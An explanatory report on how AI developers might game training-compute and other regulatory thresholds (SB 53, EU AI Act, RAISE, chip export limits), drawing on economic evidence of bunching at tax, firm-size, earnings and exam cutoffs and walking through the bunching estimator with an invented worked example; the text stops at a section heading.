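# Detecting strategic manipulation of AI metrics near regulatory and contractual thresholds

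## Which AI metrics have thresholds, and why anyone would aim for one side

Governments, AI companies and their customers often use numerical thresholds to decide when a duty begins. A developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model must publish safety documents. A chip whose performance exceeds a set level becomes harder to export. Strategic manipulation, or gaming, means moving a metric to the convenient side of a threshold because of what the threshold triggers. Economists have studied the same conduct among taxpayers, firms and schools, and some of their statistical methods carry over to AI. Lawmakers use thresholds despite their known faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called them "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy".

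A hypothetical developer had revenue of $600 million last year and now plans to train a model with 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) used in training. That is just above the 10^26 threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Above the threshold, a developer of this size must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the developer instead stops at 0.99 × 10^26, about three per cent less than planned, and has no other model above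 the threshold, none of these requirements apply, and the reduction would hardly change what the model can do.

### Notches and kinks

Economists call the measured quantity, here training compute, the running variable. The threshold, or cutoff, is the value at which a consequence begins. It is a notch if the total cost or benefit jumps there, and a kink if only the rate on further units changes, as when a higher income tax rate applies only to earnings above a certain sum.

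California's compute threshold is a notch, because a developer takes on all the duties once a run crosses 10^26 operations, and further compute adds none. If complying cost $5 million, to use an invented figure, the developer would pay that amount for a run at 1.001 × 10^26 or at 1.5 × 10^26, but nothing for a run at the threshold. Replacing the duties with a levy of $100,000 for every 10^24 operations above the threshold would create a kink. The developer would still pay $5 million for the run at 1.5 × 10^26, but only $10,000 for the run at 1.001 × 10^26.

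A little algebra gives the general reason. Let B(x) be what a developer gains from a run of size x after paying for chips and electricity, let T be the threshold, and let F be the fixed cost of the duties. With a notch, cutting back to the line pays whenever

B(x) − B(T) < F.

For a plan barely above T, the left side is close to zero, so even a small F is enough. With a kink that charges a rate r, the most the developer can save by cutting back is r(x − T), which also shrinks towards zero as x approaches T. Some motive to trim remains, but replanning a training run takes effort, which can easily outweigh the saving near a kink. A notch also leaves a range just above T where no developer who could freely adjust would want to be. Some developers will be there anyway because they cannot adjust, did not think about the rule or did not care.

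If enough developers aim for the favourable side of a threshold, cases pile up there, a pattern economists call bunching. That side may be below the threshold, as with a legal limit on compute, or above it, as with a contractual minimum for a reliability score.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union's training compute threshold is one-tenth of California's. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore counts as one with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. New York and Illinois have copied California's figures. The table draws on the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures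 Act*, which began as SB 315. For chips, it uses the rule on sales to China and Macau from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export control agency.

| Rule | Running variable and threshold | What begins at the line | Who supplies the figure | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, notice to the Commission, duties to assess and reduce risk | The provider | European Commission |
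| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; for the heavier duties, also revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Model reports and incident reports; above both lines, a safety framework, risk summaries and exposure to civil penalties | The developer, with no duty to publish it | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two lines | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; above both lines, also a filing and a share of the regulator's costs | The developer | New York State Assembly |
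| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same two lines | Similar duties; above both lines, a filing and a fee from 2027, a framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 | The developer | Illinois General Assembly |
| US chip export rule, January 2026 | Total processing performance of 21,000; memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | Below both, case-by-case review of a licence; otherwise a presumption of denial | The licence applicant, from the chip's specifications | Bureau of Industry and Security |
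| A developer's own safety framework | Result of a test for dangerous abilities, at a level the developer chooses | The safeguards that the framework promises | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | AGORA |
| A service contract | Share of customer queries that an AI system resolves, say 80 per cent | A refund if the share falls below the line | Usually the supplier | Invented example |

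Not all of these thresholds apply yet. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's codified law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect a year later, as does the Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the duties took effect before the power to fine providers, which starts on 2 August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission).

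SB 53 gives a developer's own framework legal weight, even though the company writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds it uses, and it faces a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. The law does not prescribe what those thresholds should be.

Across the rows, the party with a stake in the number usually supplies it. In California, the public report for a new model must include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to include training compute. A developer that places itself below the compute threshold does not have to publish even that report. The Illinois audit will not close this gap, because only large developers above the compute threshold must hire an auditor, so a company that places itself below the threshold does not need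 to have its compute count audited.

European law gives the regulator more information and discretion. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of knowing that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore doesn't fully determine a model's status. Staying below it removes the presumption of systemic risk and the duty to notify, but doesn't rule out designation.

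### How strong the motive is

A notch gives developers a reason to stay below the line, but that reason may be weak. A company with $80 million in revenue that crosses California's threshold of 10^26 operations must provide a short report with each new model, including a list of supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and respect some whistleblower protections. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, which this company is not. It seems unlikely to redesign a training run to avoid these duties.

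Companies with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, but a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one. The larger expense may well be staff time, legal exposure and disclosure, which the statutes don't quantify. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty adds less cost for them. European fines can be far larger, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

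Two features of the state laws limit which companies would gain from staying below a threshold. First, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold, and that status brings the requirement for a framework and, in Illinois, an audit. Each later model above the threshold requires another report but not another framework, so a company's obligations increase most the first time it crosses. Second, the heavier duties apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds. A company can avoid them by staying below either one, but moving the work into a small subsidiary does not help because the revenue test counts affiliates.

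The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on how far above it a developer plans to go. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by four-fifths to get below the state threshold, and avoiding paperwork could not justify that. The incentive is strongest for developers whose planned runs are already close to the threshold, and there are not many of them yet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European threshold is lower relative to current models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. As models grow, more companies will come close enough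 to a threshold to consider staying below it, while the largest will be too far above it for that to be an option.

The stakes are much higher for chip exports, where the threshold can decide whether a product has a realistic chance of reaching the Chinese market. Export regulators openly expect companies to try to avoid the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to remote computing in November 2026, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gave the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

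### Four ways to end up below a line

If the developer that planned for 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP ends up with a figure of 0.99 × 10^26, we can't tell from the number alone how the figure came to be lower.

The company may have trained a smaller model, or trained the same model on less data. This is a real response, meaning that the activity itself changed, but the finished system need not be less capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers can make up for less training with more computation when the model is used, for instance by letting it reason longer or make several attempts at an answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24. The state laws count only training operations, so they exclude the extra computation during use.

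Or the company may have trained exactly the model it planned but counted the computation differently, which is an accounting response. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training text with another model. A developer that leaves this computation out may bring its total below the threshold without changing the project.

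Misreporting is simpler. The company's records show 1.02 × 10^26, and its staff know this is the correct total under the legal definition, but it tells a regulator or a customer that the total is 0.99 × 10^26.

The remaining possibility is that training stopped for a reason unrelated to the threshold, because the money ran out, the lease on the computers ended, or the engineers judged that more training would bring too little improvement. AMD's MI325X chip shows that closeness to a threshold can be misleading. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from the data-centre contractor Introl, puts the chip's total processing performance at 20,800, within one per cent of the 21,000 limit. The order of events suggests that officials set the limit to fit the chip, rather than AMD designing the chip to fit the limit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December that the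 government would allow sales of the MI325X and Nvidia's H200, and the rule containing the limit followed on 15 January 2026.

The law treats these cases differently. Training a smaller model is lawful, and so is landing below a threshold by chance. An accounting response is lawful if the definition allows it. Leaving out synthetic data is at least arguable under SB 53, while leaving out reinforcement learning contradicts the text. California's definition of a frontier developer also covers one that has started training and "intends to use" the necessary compute, so scaling back a training plan before the run begins is safer than abandoning it halfway.

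Misreporting a metric can break the law, sometimes indirectly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It has no separate offence of misstating training compute, but a developer whose compute exceeds the threshold must provide the required documents whatever figure it reports, and a large developer that withholds them is liable. In the EU, a provider that hides a model above the threshold breaches its duty to notify. Between private parties, a knowingly false figure can be a breach of contract or fraud.

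Developers can defeat a rule's purpose without breaking the law. If they trim their training runs to stay below a threshold and recover the lost ability when the model is used, the public bears the risk without getting the safety documents, even though nobody has lied. An investigator looking for fraud therefore needs different evidence from a legislator asking whether the threshold works, even when both start from the same cluster of figures just below it. Both also need to know whether gaming can be detected in the data at all, and whether thresholds can be designed to reduce it.

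## What firms and schools do at tax, size, earnings and exam thresholds

Economists and education researchers have found bunching, a pile of cases beside a threshold, in company registers, tax files, annual accounts and school exam results. The bunching was usually easier to spot than to explain. Researchers still disagree about what people did to produce it, in one case over the same firms in the same years.

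### French firms at 50 employees

In the 2000s, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for the effect of these rules in the tax records of all French firms, about 2.2 million a year, from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimate used 41,067 manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 workers in 2000.

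Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so a plot of the number of firms against their size, with both on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line. France has too many firms for this line at about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and too few firms from there up to about 59. The line then resumes with the same slope but at a lower level. An unbroken line is the counterfactual distribution, the surplus below 50 is the excess mass, and the shortfall above it is the missing mass. The American distribution has no such surplus.

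To estimate the cost of the duties from this shape, Garicano and colleagues assumed that more able managers run larger firms, and that a manager who wants slightly more than 49 employees weighs the profit from growing against the cost of the duties. The width of the gap above 49 then indicates how large a manager must want the firm to be before paying that cost is worthwhile. The lower level of the line beyond 59 indicates how much the duties add to the cost of each worker. They estimated that the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on the wages of every employee in a firm above the threshold. The total cost jumps by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage when the firm hires its fiftieth employee and grows with each further hire, so the French threshold is a notch followed by a steeper rise in costs.

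The 2.3 per cent estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly a manager's effectiveness declines as the firm grows. Other values from the economic literature gave results between 0.7 and 5.9 per cent. Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3 per cent if they adjust fully.

These estimates assume that firms in the bulge really stayed small, and some evidence supports this. Twelve per cent of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4 per cent of firms with 47 still had 47. Annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6 per cent just below the threshold, as one would expect if managers had existing staff work longer instead of hiring. Garicano and colleagues doubted that false headcounts could explain much of the bulge, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and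 prison, workers are harder to hide than revenue, and France had 2,190 inspectors checking compliance. They also considered whether owners were splitting one firm into several small ones, but found the same break among firms that belonged to no group.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reached a very different conclusion by comparing two records of the same workforce. An employer reports a headcount on the firm's tax return and separately sends the social security system a file on every employee, with the dates and hours of each job. Askenazy and colleagues used the social security files to recalculate the headcount each firm should have reported on its tax return, and the peak at 49 disappeared.

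A rebuilt headcount contains errors, which can hide a real peak. Garicano and colleagues had found a jump in the social security data, though it was less clear than the one in the tax data. To check whether errors were hiding a peak, Askenazy and colleagues looked at how far each declared figure fell short of the rebuilt one. Firms with a rebuilt headcount of 50 were unusually likely to have declared exactly one employee too few. The common shortfall was two at 51 and three at 52, in each case the number that brought the declared figure down to 49. This pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random error should have produced a similar pattern of overstated headcounts, but there was none.

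This is strong evidence that many employers misreported, but it doesn't identify which ones. Only 10 to 20 per cent of declared headcounts matched the rebuilt figure exactly. About half of firms declared too few employees even at sizes where they had nothing to gain, perhaps because they left out trainees or rounded badly. Near the threshold, that share rose to about 70 per cent. The rise shows manipulation, but a low figure from any single firm could still be an ordinary mistake.

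Employers could safely understate their headcount because the tax office neither used it to calculate tax nor checked it. Understating it benefited them because unions and employees relied on the public figure, having no access to the contracts needed for the legal count. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reached 50, but not when the reconstructed full-time equivalent did, even though the labour code uses the full-time equivalent to decide which firms need a council.

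If employers misstated their size, some of the evidence that firms really changed their behaviour is doubtful too. Garicano and colleagues found that investment per worker spiked just below 50 employees, and took this to mean that firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. Dividing the same investment by an understated headcount would also produce a spike. On the rebuilt measure, firms that declared 49 employees grew as much as firms that declared similar numbers. Askenazy and colleagues concluded that the duties may cost the economy much less than earlier estimates implied, though they accept that the cost isn't zero and found slight signs that the threshold also affected real growth.

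Some firms did not need to lie about their size, because the legal method of counting employees was complicated enough to dispute. In a case that France's highest civil court decided in 2017, employees claimed that their company should have shared its profits in 2005. The works council's auditor calculated that the company had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. The court accepted the higher figure, eight years after the employees brought the case.

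### Spanish firms below €6 million

The French rules impose duties on larger firms, while Spain's revenue threshold determines how closely the tax authority monitors a firm. Firms above and below €6 million in annual revenue face the same tax schedule and file the same returns, but a special unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitors those above. The threshold is useful for studying evasion because the only benefit of staying below it is less scrutiny.

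*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015; journal version 2018) used the financial statements that Spanish firms must file by law, covering 1995 to 2007 and more than 80 per cent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. An unusually large number of firms reported revenue just under €6 million. The size of this surplus implied that firms at the threshold had reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 per cent. Many firms did not react at all, because evasion takes effort and sales are hard to control. Those that did reduced their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000 on average.

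A firm can report lower revenue because it sells less or because it hides sales. To distinguish the two, the study compared what firms on each side of the €6 million threshold spent on materials and on wages, as shares of reported revenue. If some firms really restrict their output to stay under the threshold, they would be more productive than other firms of that size and need less of both inputs for each euro of sales. Both shares should then be lower just below the threshold than just above it.

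Concealment leaves different traces in a firm's reported cost shares. An invented firm with true revenue of €6.3 million spends half of it on materials and a fifth on wages. If it hides €400,000 of sales but declares all its costs, its reported revenue falls to €5.9 million, the materials share rises to 53 per cent and the wage share rises to 21 per cent. But a firm with undeclared cash income can also pay undeclared wages, which saves payroll tax. If this firm pays €200,000 of its wages off the books, its reported wage share drops to 18 per cent.

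The Spanish accounts fit the second explanation. On average, firms just below the threshold spent a larger share on materials and a smaller share on wages than firms just above it. A cut in output alone cannot produce that combination. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also ruled out that firms below the threshold naturally used less labour. Their comparison does not show how much of the €94,000 firms hid and how much they never produced, so some firms may still have turned business away.

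The reaction also varied by type of business, and was strongest among firms such as heavy manufacturers and wholesalers and weaker among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to other businesses leave invoices with both buyer and seller, which an auditor can compare, while sales to the public often leave little record. Closer monitoring was therefore a greater threat to firms whose records would reveal misreporting. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) reported the same relation in the published article.

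### Small losses and small profits

Investors, lenders and managers treat zero earnings and last year's profit as thresholds, though no law sets either. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits among the many companies they examined. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings from the previous year and unusually many small increases. They concluded that managers adjust reported earnings to stay above these thresholds, which accountants call earnings management.

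Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 finance executives about earnings reporting for *The economic implications*, and 78 per cent said they would sacrifice long-term value for smooth earnings. Smoothing earnings is a broader aim than meeting one target, so this figure does not measure how many would act to turn a small loss into a profit. The researchers also found that firms would give up economic value to meet a short-run target because the market punishes a miss severely.

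The executives also preferred real actions to accounting choices. A company that expects to miss its target could cancel advertising in December or lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. The executives would rather cancel the advertising, even though that may damage the business and the lower estimate may be within the accounting rules. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs of such behaviour among firms reporting small annual profits, and judged that an effort to avoid losses explained it better than an ordinary reaction to business conditions.

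Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that researchers' own methods had produced much of the scarcity of small losses in earnings data. Because companies differ greatly in size, researchers often divide each company's earnings by its share price or market value before comparing them. Investors usually value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones, so this division can place a profit and a loss of the same size at different distances from zero. For example, a $1 million profit is 0.5 per cent of market value for a company worth $200 million, while a $1 million loss is 1.25 per cent for a company worth $80 million. In a histogram with bars one percentage point wide, the profit falls in the first bar above zero and the loss in the second bar below it. Across thousands of companies, this effect makes small losses scarce even though nobody has altered a figure.

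Sample selection can have the same effect. Many studies use only companies that financial analysts follow. If analysts are less likely to follow a company with a small loss than one with a small profit, these samples will contain too few small losses. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of an earnings distribution is not in itself evidence of earnings management. In *Earnings Management?* (2009), they gave further examples and called for evidence beyond the shape.

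In their reply, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) noted that the examples in these papers make the discontinuity disappear by changing the research design. Either design could be at fault, since a poor one can hide a real jump as easily as create a false one. They also cited the executives' willingness to bear real costs to meet benchmarks, and a later survey in which 99.4 per cent of chief financial officers said that at least some firms manage earnings. These answers establish that earnings management exists, but they provide much less evidence of how many of the missing small losses it accounts for, which is what Durtschi and Easton dispute.

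Hemmer and Labro (2019), in *Management by the Numbers*, offer another explanation for the discontinuity at zero earnings. They modelled the distribution of earnings when managers report truthfully and use honest accounts to make business decisions. A manager who sees from these accounts that a project is failing can abandon it, which changes later earnings, so there is no reason to expect a smooth curve through zero. Degiannakis (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management*, adds tax effects as a possible explanation and notes a study of debt ratios in which the discontinuity depended on the width of the histogram bars. The paper still supports Burgstahler and Dichev's conclusion, using a different method.

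Manipulation is hard to detect at zero earnings because profitable and loss-making companies differ in many other ways, whereas French firms with 49 and 50 employees have little reason to differ except for the law. Durtschi and Easton's objection therefore applies more strongly to earnings than to headcounts, and Burgstahler and Dichev's histogram supports a weaker conclusion than the French one, even though both have a gap on one side of the threshold and a cluster on the other.

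### Exam scores at the pass mark

For years, New York high schools marked their own students' Regents Examinations, on which 65 was a passing score. Students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history, according to a Stanford University article about research on the exams (Andrews, 2016).

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues traced the manipulation of exam scores near the cutoffs to the teachers who marked the exams. In the working-paper version, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of these scores. Teachers were more likely to inflate a score near a cutoff if the student had otherwise done well, so they seem to have been partly correcting what they saw as an unlucky result.

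Teachers who inflated exam scores do not seem to have done it for money. Analysts quoted in Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* called the practice a possible "cultural norm" among the city's high schools, in which teachers spared students from retaking an exam or losing a more advanced diploma. According to Dee and colleagues, an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10.

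After newspapers covered the scores, New York reformed the system and moved marking away from the students' own schools. The Fordham Institute reports that the tampering appeared to end soon afterwards. A shortage of 64s could in principle come from the exam itself, for instance if the table that converts raw marks into final scores made 64 hard to obtain, but that would not depend on who marked the exam. Because the pattern went away when the marking arrangements changed, the case against the markers is much stronger than it would be from a histogram alone, and stronger than any available for company earnings.

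### What carries over to AI

The French employers and the New York teachers reported the numbers that determined the outcome, and they faced little risk in changing them. AI developers are in a similar position when they count their own training compute or grade their own safety tests. The French case also bears on whether developers would try to avoid the duties in the state AI laws. If Askenazy and colleagues are right, many employers understated their size because doing so had almost no downside, so even a light duty was worth avoiding. A developer with a modest motive might likewise leave a training run unchanged but choose a more favorable way to count its compute. The developer would face more risk than the employers did, however, because a low figure does not protect a large developer from California's civil penalties.

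The Spanish tax unit and the Illinois audit requirement both bring closer inspection only above a threshold, so the figures just below it are checked least.

The statistical methods transfer less well to AI. France and Spain provided thousands of firms, whereas only a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP by the law firm Crowell & Moring's count. Suppose that five models fell just below a compute threshold and one just above, the same five-to-one ratio as in the New York English exam. If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, the probability that at least five of the six fell below would be about 11 per cent. A split of 500 below and 100 above would almost never happen by chance.

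Outsiders also lack a full list of AI models. The French and Spanish researchers could examine firms on both sides of the threshold because all those firms had to file returns or accounts. The AI laws mostly require disclosure only above the threshold, so a researcher relying on those disclosures would see the models above it but few of those below. This is an extreme form of Durtschi and Easton's selection problem, and here it would tend to hide bunching.

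Researchers can estimate training compute themselves, but errors in their estimates can hide a peak just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues started with a theoretical distribution of firm sizes that had a sharp peak at 49. When they added measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, the peak became almost impossible to see. An error of that size is a factor of about 1.6, so estimates of a true figure of 10^26 FLOP would typically range from 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^26. Askenazy and colleagues got around a similar problem because employers had also reported the same workers to a second office for a different purpose. For a training run, the nearest equivalent would be bills for computing time or electricity, which developers normally keep private.

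Companies also publish accounts every year, so Garicano and colleagues could see firms remaining at 49 employees, and Askenazy and colleagues could compare under-reporting firms before and after. A developer usually trains and releases a given model only once. Its next model is a different product, often much larger, so it does not show whether the developer kept the first below a threshold on purpose. French firm sizes also changed little from year to year, which made the missing firms above 50 employees easy to notice. Growth in training compute, however, can empty the range below a threshold within a few years, even if no developer is responding to the law.

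## Measuring excess cases beside a threshold

Garicano and colleagues could estimate how French firms would have been distributed without the threshold because firm sizes usually follow a power law. Training compute, chip performance and test scores follow no known law of this kind, so a researcher has to estimate that distribution from the data. Economists do this with the bunching estimator. They fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold, extend it across the region around the threshold, and measure how far the actual number of cases there departs from the curve.

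*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) used bunching in this way at kinks in the US income tax. Raj Chetty and three co-authors introduced the usual curve-fitting step a year later, according to *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021). *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) extended the method to notches, using tax records from Pakistan.

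### From bins to excess mass

The researcher first sorts the cases into bins of equal width and counts the cases in each. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012), an earlier version of the Pakistani study, used bins of 100 rupees of income. The researcher then marks off a window around the threshold that includes every bin the threshold may have disturbed, both the pile on the favourable side and the gap on the other, and fits a curve, usually a polynomial, to the bins outside the window. Extending the curve across the window gives a counterfactual count for each bin inside it.

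The last step is subtraction. If cⱼ is the observed count in bin j and ĉⱼ is the counterfactual count, the excess mass is

B = Σ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ), summed over the window's bins on the favourable side.

The missing mass is the sum of ĉⱼ − cⱼ over the window's bins on the other side. Sixteen extra cases are a large pile where a bin normally holds 20 and a trivial one where it holds 2,000, so economists divide by h₀, the counterfactual count per bin at the threshold:

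b = B / h₀.

The unit of b is bins. A value of 1 means that the pile contains one extra bin's worth of cases.

Round numbers can inflate the count of excess cases. Almost 60 per cent of self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani records reported income in even thousands, and the tax thresholds were also round numbers, so part of each cluster would have been there even if the tax rate had not changed at the threshold. Kleven and Waseem allowed for this by measuring the clusters at equally round incomes where the tax rate did not change. Outside estimates of training compute have the same weakness, because anyone making a rough estimate is likely to choose a round figure like 10^26.

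### A worked example

The counts below are invented. They show training runs on either side of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Each bin is 0.05 wide on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so its upper edge is about 12 per cent higher than its lower edge. Every bin beyond those shown, on both sides, holds 20 runs, so the fitted curve is a flat line at 20.

| Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | Observed | Counterfactual | Difference |
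|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 to 0.79 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.79 to 0.89 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.89 to 1.00 | 36 | 20 | +16 |
| *Threshold* | | | |
| 1.00 to 1.12 | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| 1.12 to 1.26 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 1.26 to 1.41 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The excess mass is 16 and the missing mass is 12 + 4, also 16, as one would expect if developers had moved from just above the threshold to just below it. The two can differ, because a developer that cancels its project because of the rule adds to the missing mass but not to the excess mass. Here b is 16/20, or 0.8 bins.

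The size of the response that b implies depends on the kind of threshold. At a kink, the developers who stop at the threshold are those who had planned runs in a band just above it. The band must have held 16 runs, and at 20 runs per bin it was 0.8 bins wide, or 0.04 on the logarithmic scale. Since 10^0.04 is about 1.10, the developer at the top of the band had planned a run about 10 per cent above the threshold. Developers with larger plans would also trim them by roughly that proportion, because a kink makes every further unit of compute more expensive, so 10 per cent is an estimate of the typical response. If the response varies among developers, the estimate is an average.

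However, a kink would not produce the gap in the table, because developers with larger plans would scale them back and fill the space that others left above the threshold. At a notch, developers whose plans are far enough above the threshold have no reason to change them, so the space stays empty.

The hole's width shows how far above the threshold developers still changed their plans. In the table the observed counts return to 20 after two bins, or 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, and 10^0.10 is about 1.26. The most responsive developers therefore gave up plans as much as 26 per cent above the threshold. This figure is a maximum, since the bins are too wide to show where in the second bin the furthest of these plans were, and 12 of the 16 missing runs are from the first bin. Dividing the pile by 20 gives a smaller figure because it assumes that every run expected in the hole moved, but 24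 of the 40 are still there.

Neither calculation shows how the developers got below the threshold. They may have trained smaller models, counted differently or misreported, and B would be 16 in each case. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second record. For Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported independently, and judged that about two-thirds of the response was real.

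### How far above a notch stopping short pays

Cutting back to the threshold T pays as long as the developer gives up less than F, the fixed cost of the duties. Let V(x) be its net gain from a run of size x, and x* the size it would choose if there were no threshold. Because x* is the developer's best size, V is almost flat around it, and a slightly smaller run loses very little. A common approximation is that the loss grows with the square of the distance:

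V(x*) − V(T) ≈ k × [ln(x*/T)]².

Here k is a sum of money, larger for developers whose profits depend heavily on the exact size of the run. Setting the loss equal to F gives the largest plan that is worth cutting back:

x_max = T × e^√(F/k).

Suppose that k is $100 million and the duties cost $5 million. Stopping at the threshold then costs a developer $0.9 million if it had planned to exceed the threshold by 10 per cent, $3.3 million at 20 per cent and $6.9 million at 30 per cent. Stopping is cheaper than taking on the duties for plans up to 25 per cent above the threshold, which is close to the hole in the table. Cutting the cost of the duties to a quarter, $1.25 million, only narrows this range to 12 per cent because the range depends on the square root of the cost, so even inexpensive duties can affect a fairly wide range of plans.

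The range is narrower for a developer that wants to train a larger model but lacks the money or chips. Its V is still rising steeply at the planned size, so the loss is roughly proportional to the cut. If each extra 1 per cent of compute is worth $1 million more than it costs, and the duties cost $5 million, stopping short is worthwhile only if the planned size is up to 5 per cent above the line.

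The Pakistani results fit this reasoning. Kleven and Waseem found heavy bunching just below the notches, yet the underlying elasticity of the self-employed was only about 0.1 to 0.3. An elasticity of 0.2 means that when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra rupee they earn, they report 0.2 per cent more income. People who hardly react to ordinary tax rates will still avoid a notch, because a small change in reported income saves them a lot of tax. After a 2008 reform replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks, any remaining bunching was not statistically significant.

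### Why the hole is not empty

Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at the rate for its bracket. A self-employed person whose income crossed 300,000 rupees paid 2.5 percentage points more on all of it, which added at least 7,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 303,000 rupees would have kept more money after tax, and worked less, by earning 300,000. Whatever their preferences about work and money, people had no reason to stay in ranges like this, but Kleven and Waseem found that 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed people and about 90 per cent of the wage earners in them had not reacted to the higher tax.

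They attribute this to frictions, meaning the difficulty of adjusting and the failure to notice or understand the rule. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in these ranges, but those who had made the mistake once were more likely to make it again.

An AI developer just above a compute threshold may also have good reasons for not staying below it. F is low for a company that already has a model above the threshold or publishes a safety framework anyway, and k may be high for one that is racing a competitor. Other developers may learn that a training run will cross the threshold only when it is too late to replan it. And if the compute figures are outside estimates, some runs that appear in the hole may actually have used less compute than the threshold.

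The runs that remain can help correct the estimate. If frictions stopped a share, a, of developers from reacting, the pile is 1 − a times the size it would have been without them. Kleven and Waseem measured a in the ranges where staying made no sense, divided the pile by 1 − a, and treated the result as a lower bound on the response without frictions. They took the upper bound from the point where the observed counts rejoin the curve.

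In the worked example, 8 of the expected 20 runs remain in the first bin above the line. If frictions explain all 8, a is 0.4 and the corrected pile is 16/0.6, or about 27 runs. This equals 1.33 bins, so the response lies between 17 and 26 per cent. The lower figure is much less reliable than the equivalent figure for Pakistan. Kleven and Waseem could calculate from the tax schedule the exact range of incomes where staying made no sense. For training compute, the equivalent range depends on F and k, which outsiders don't know.

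### One pile, two unknowns

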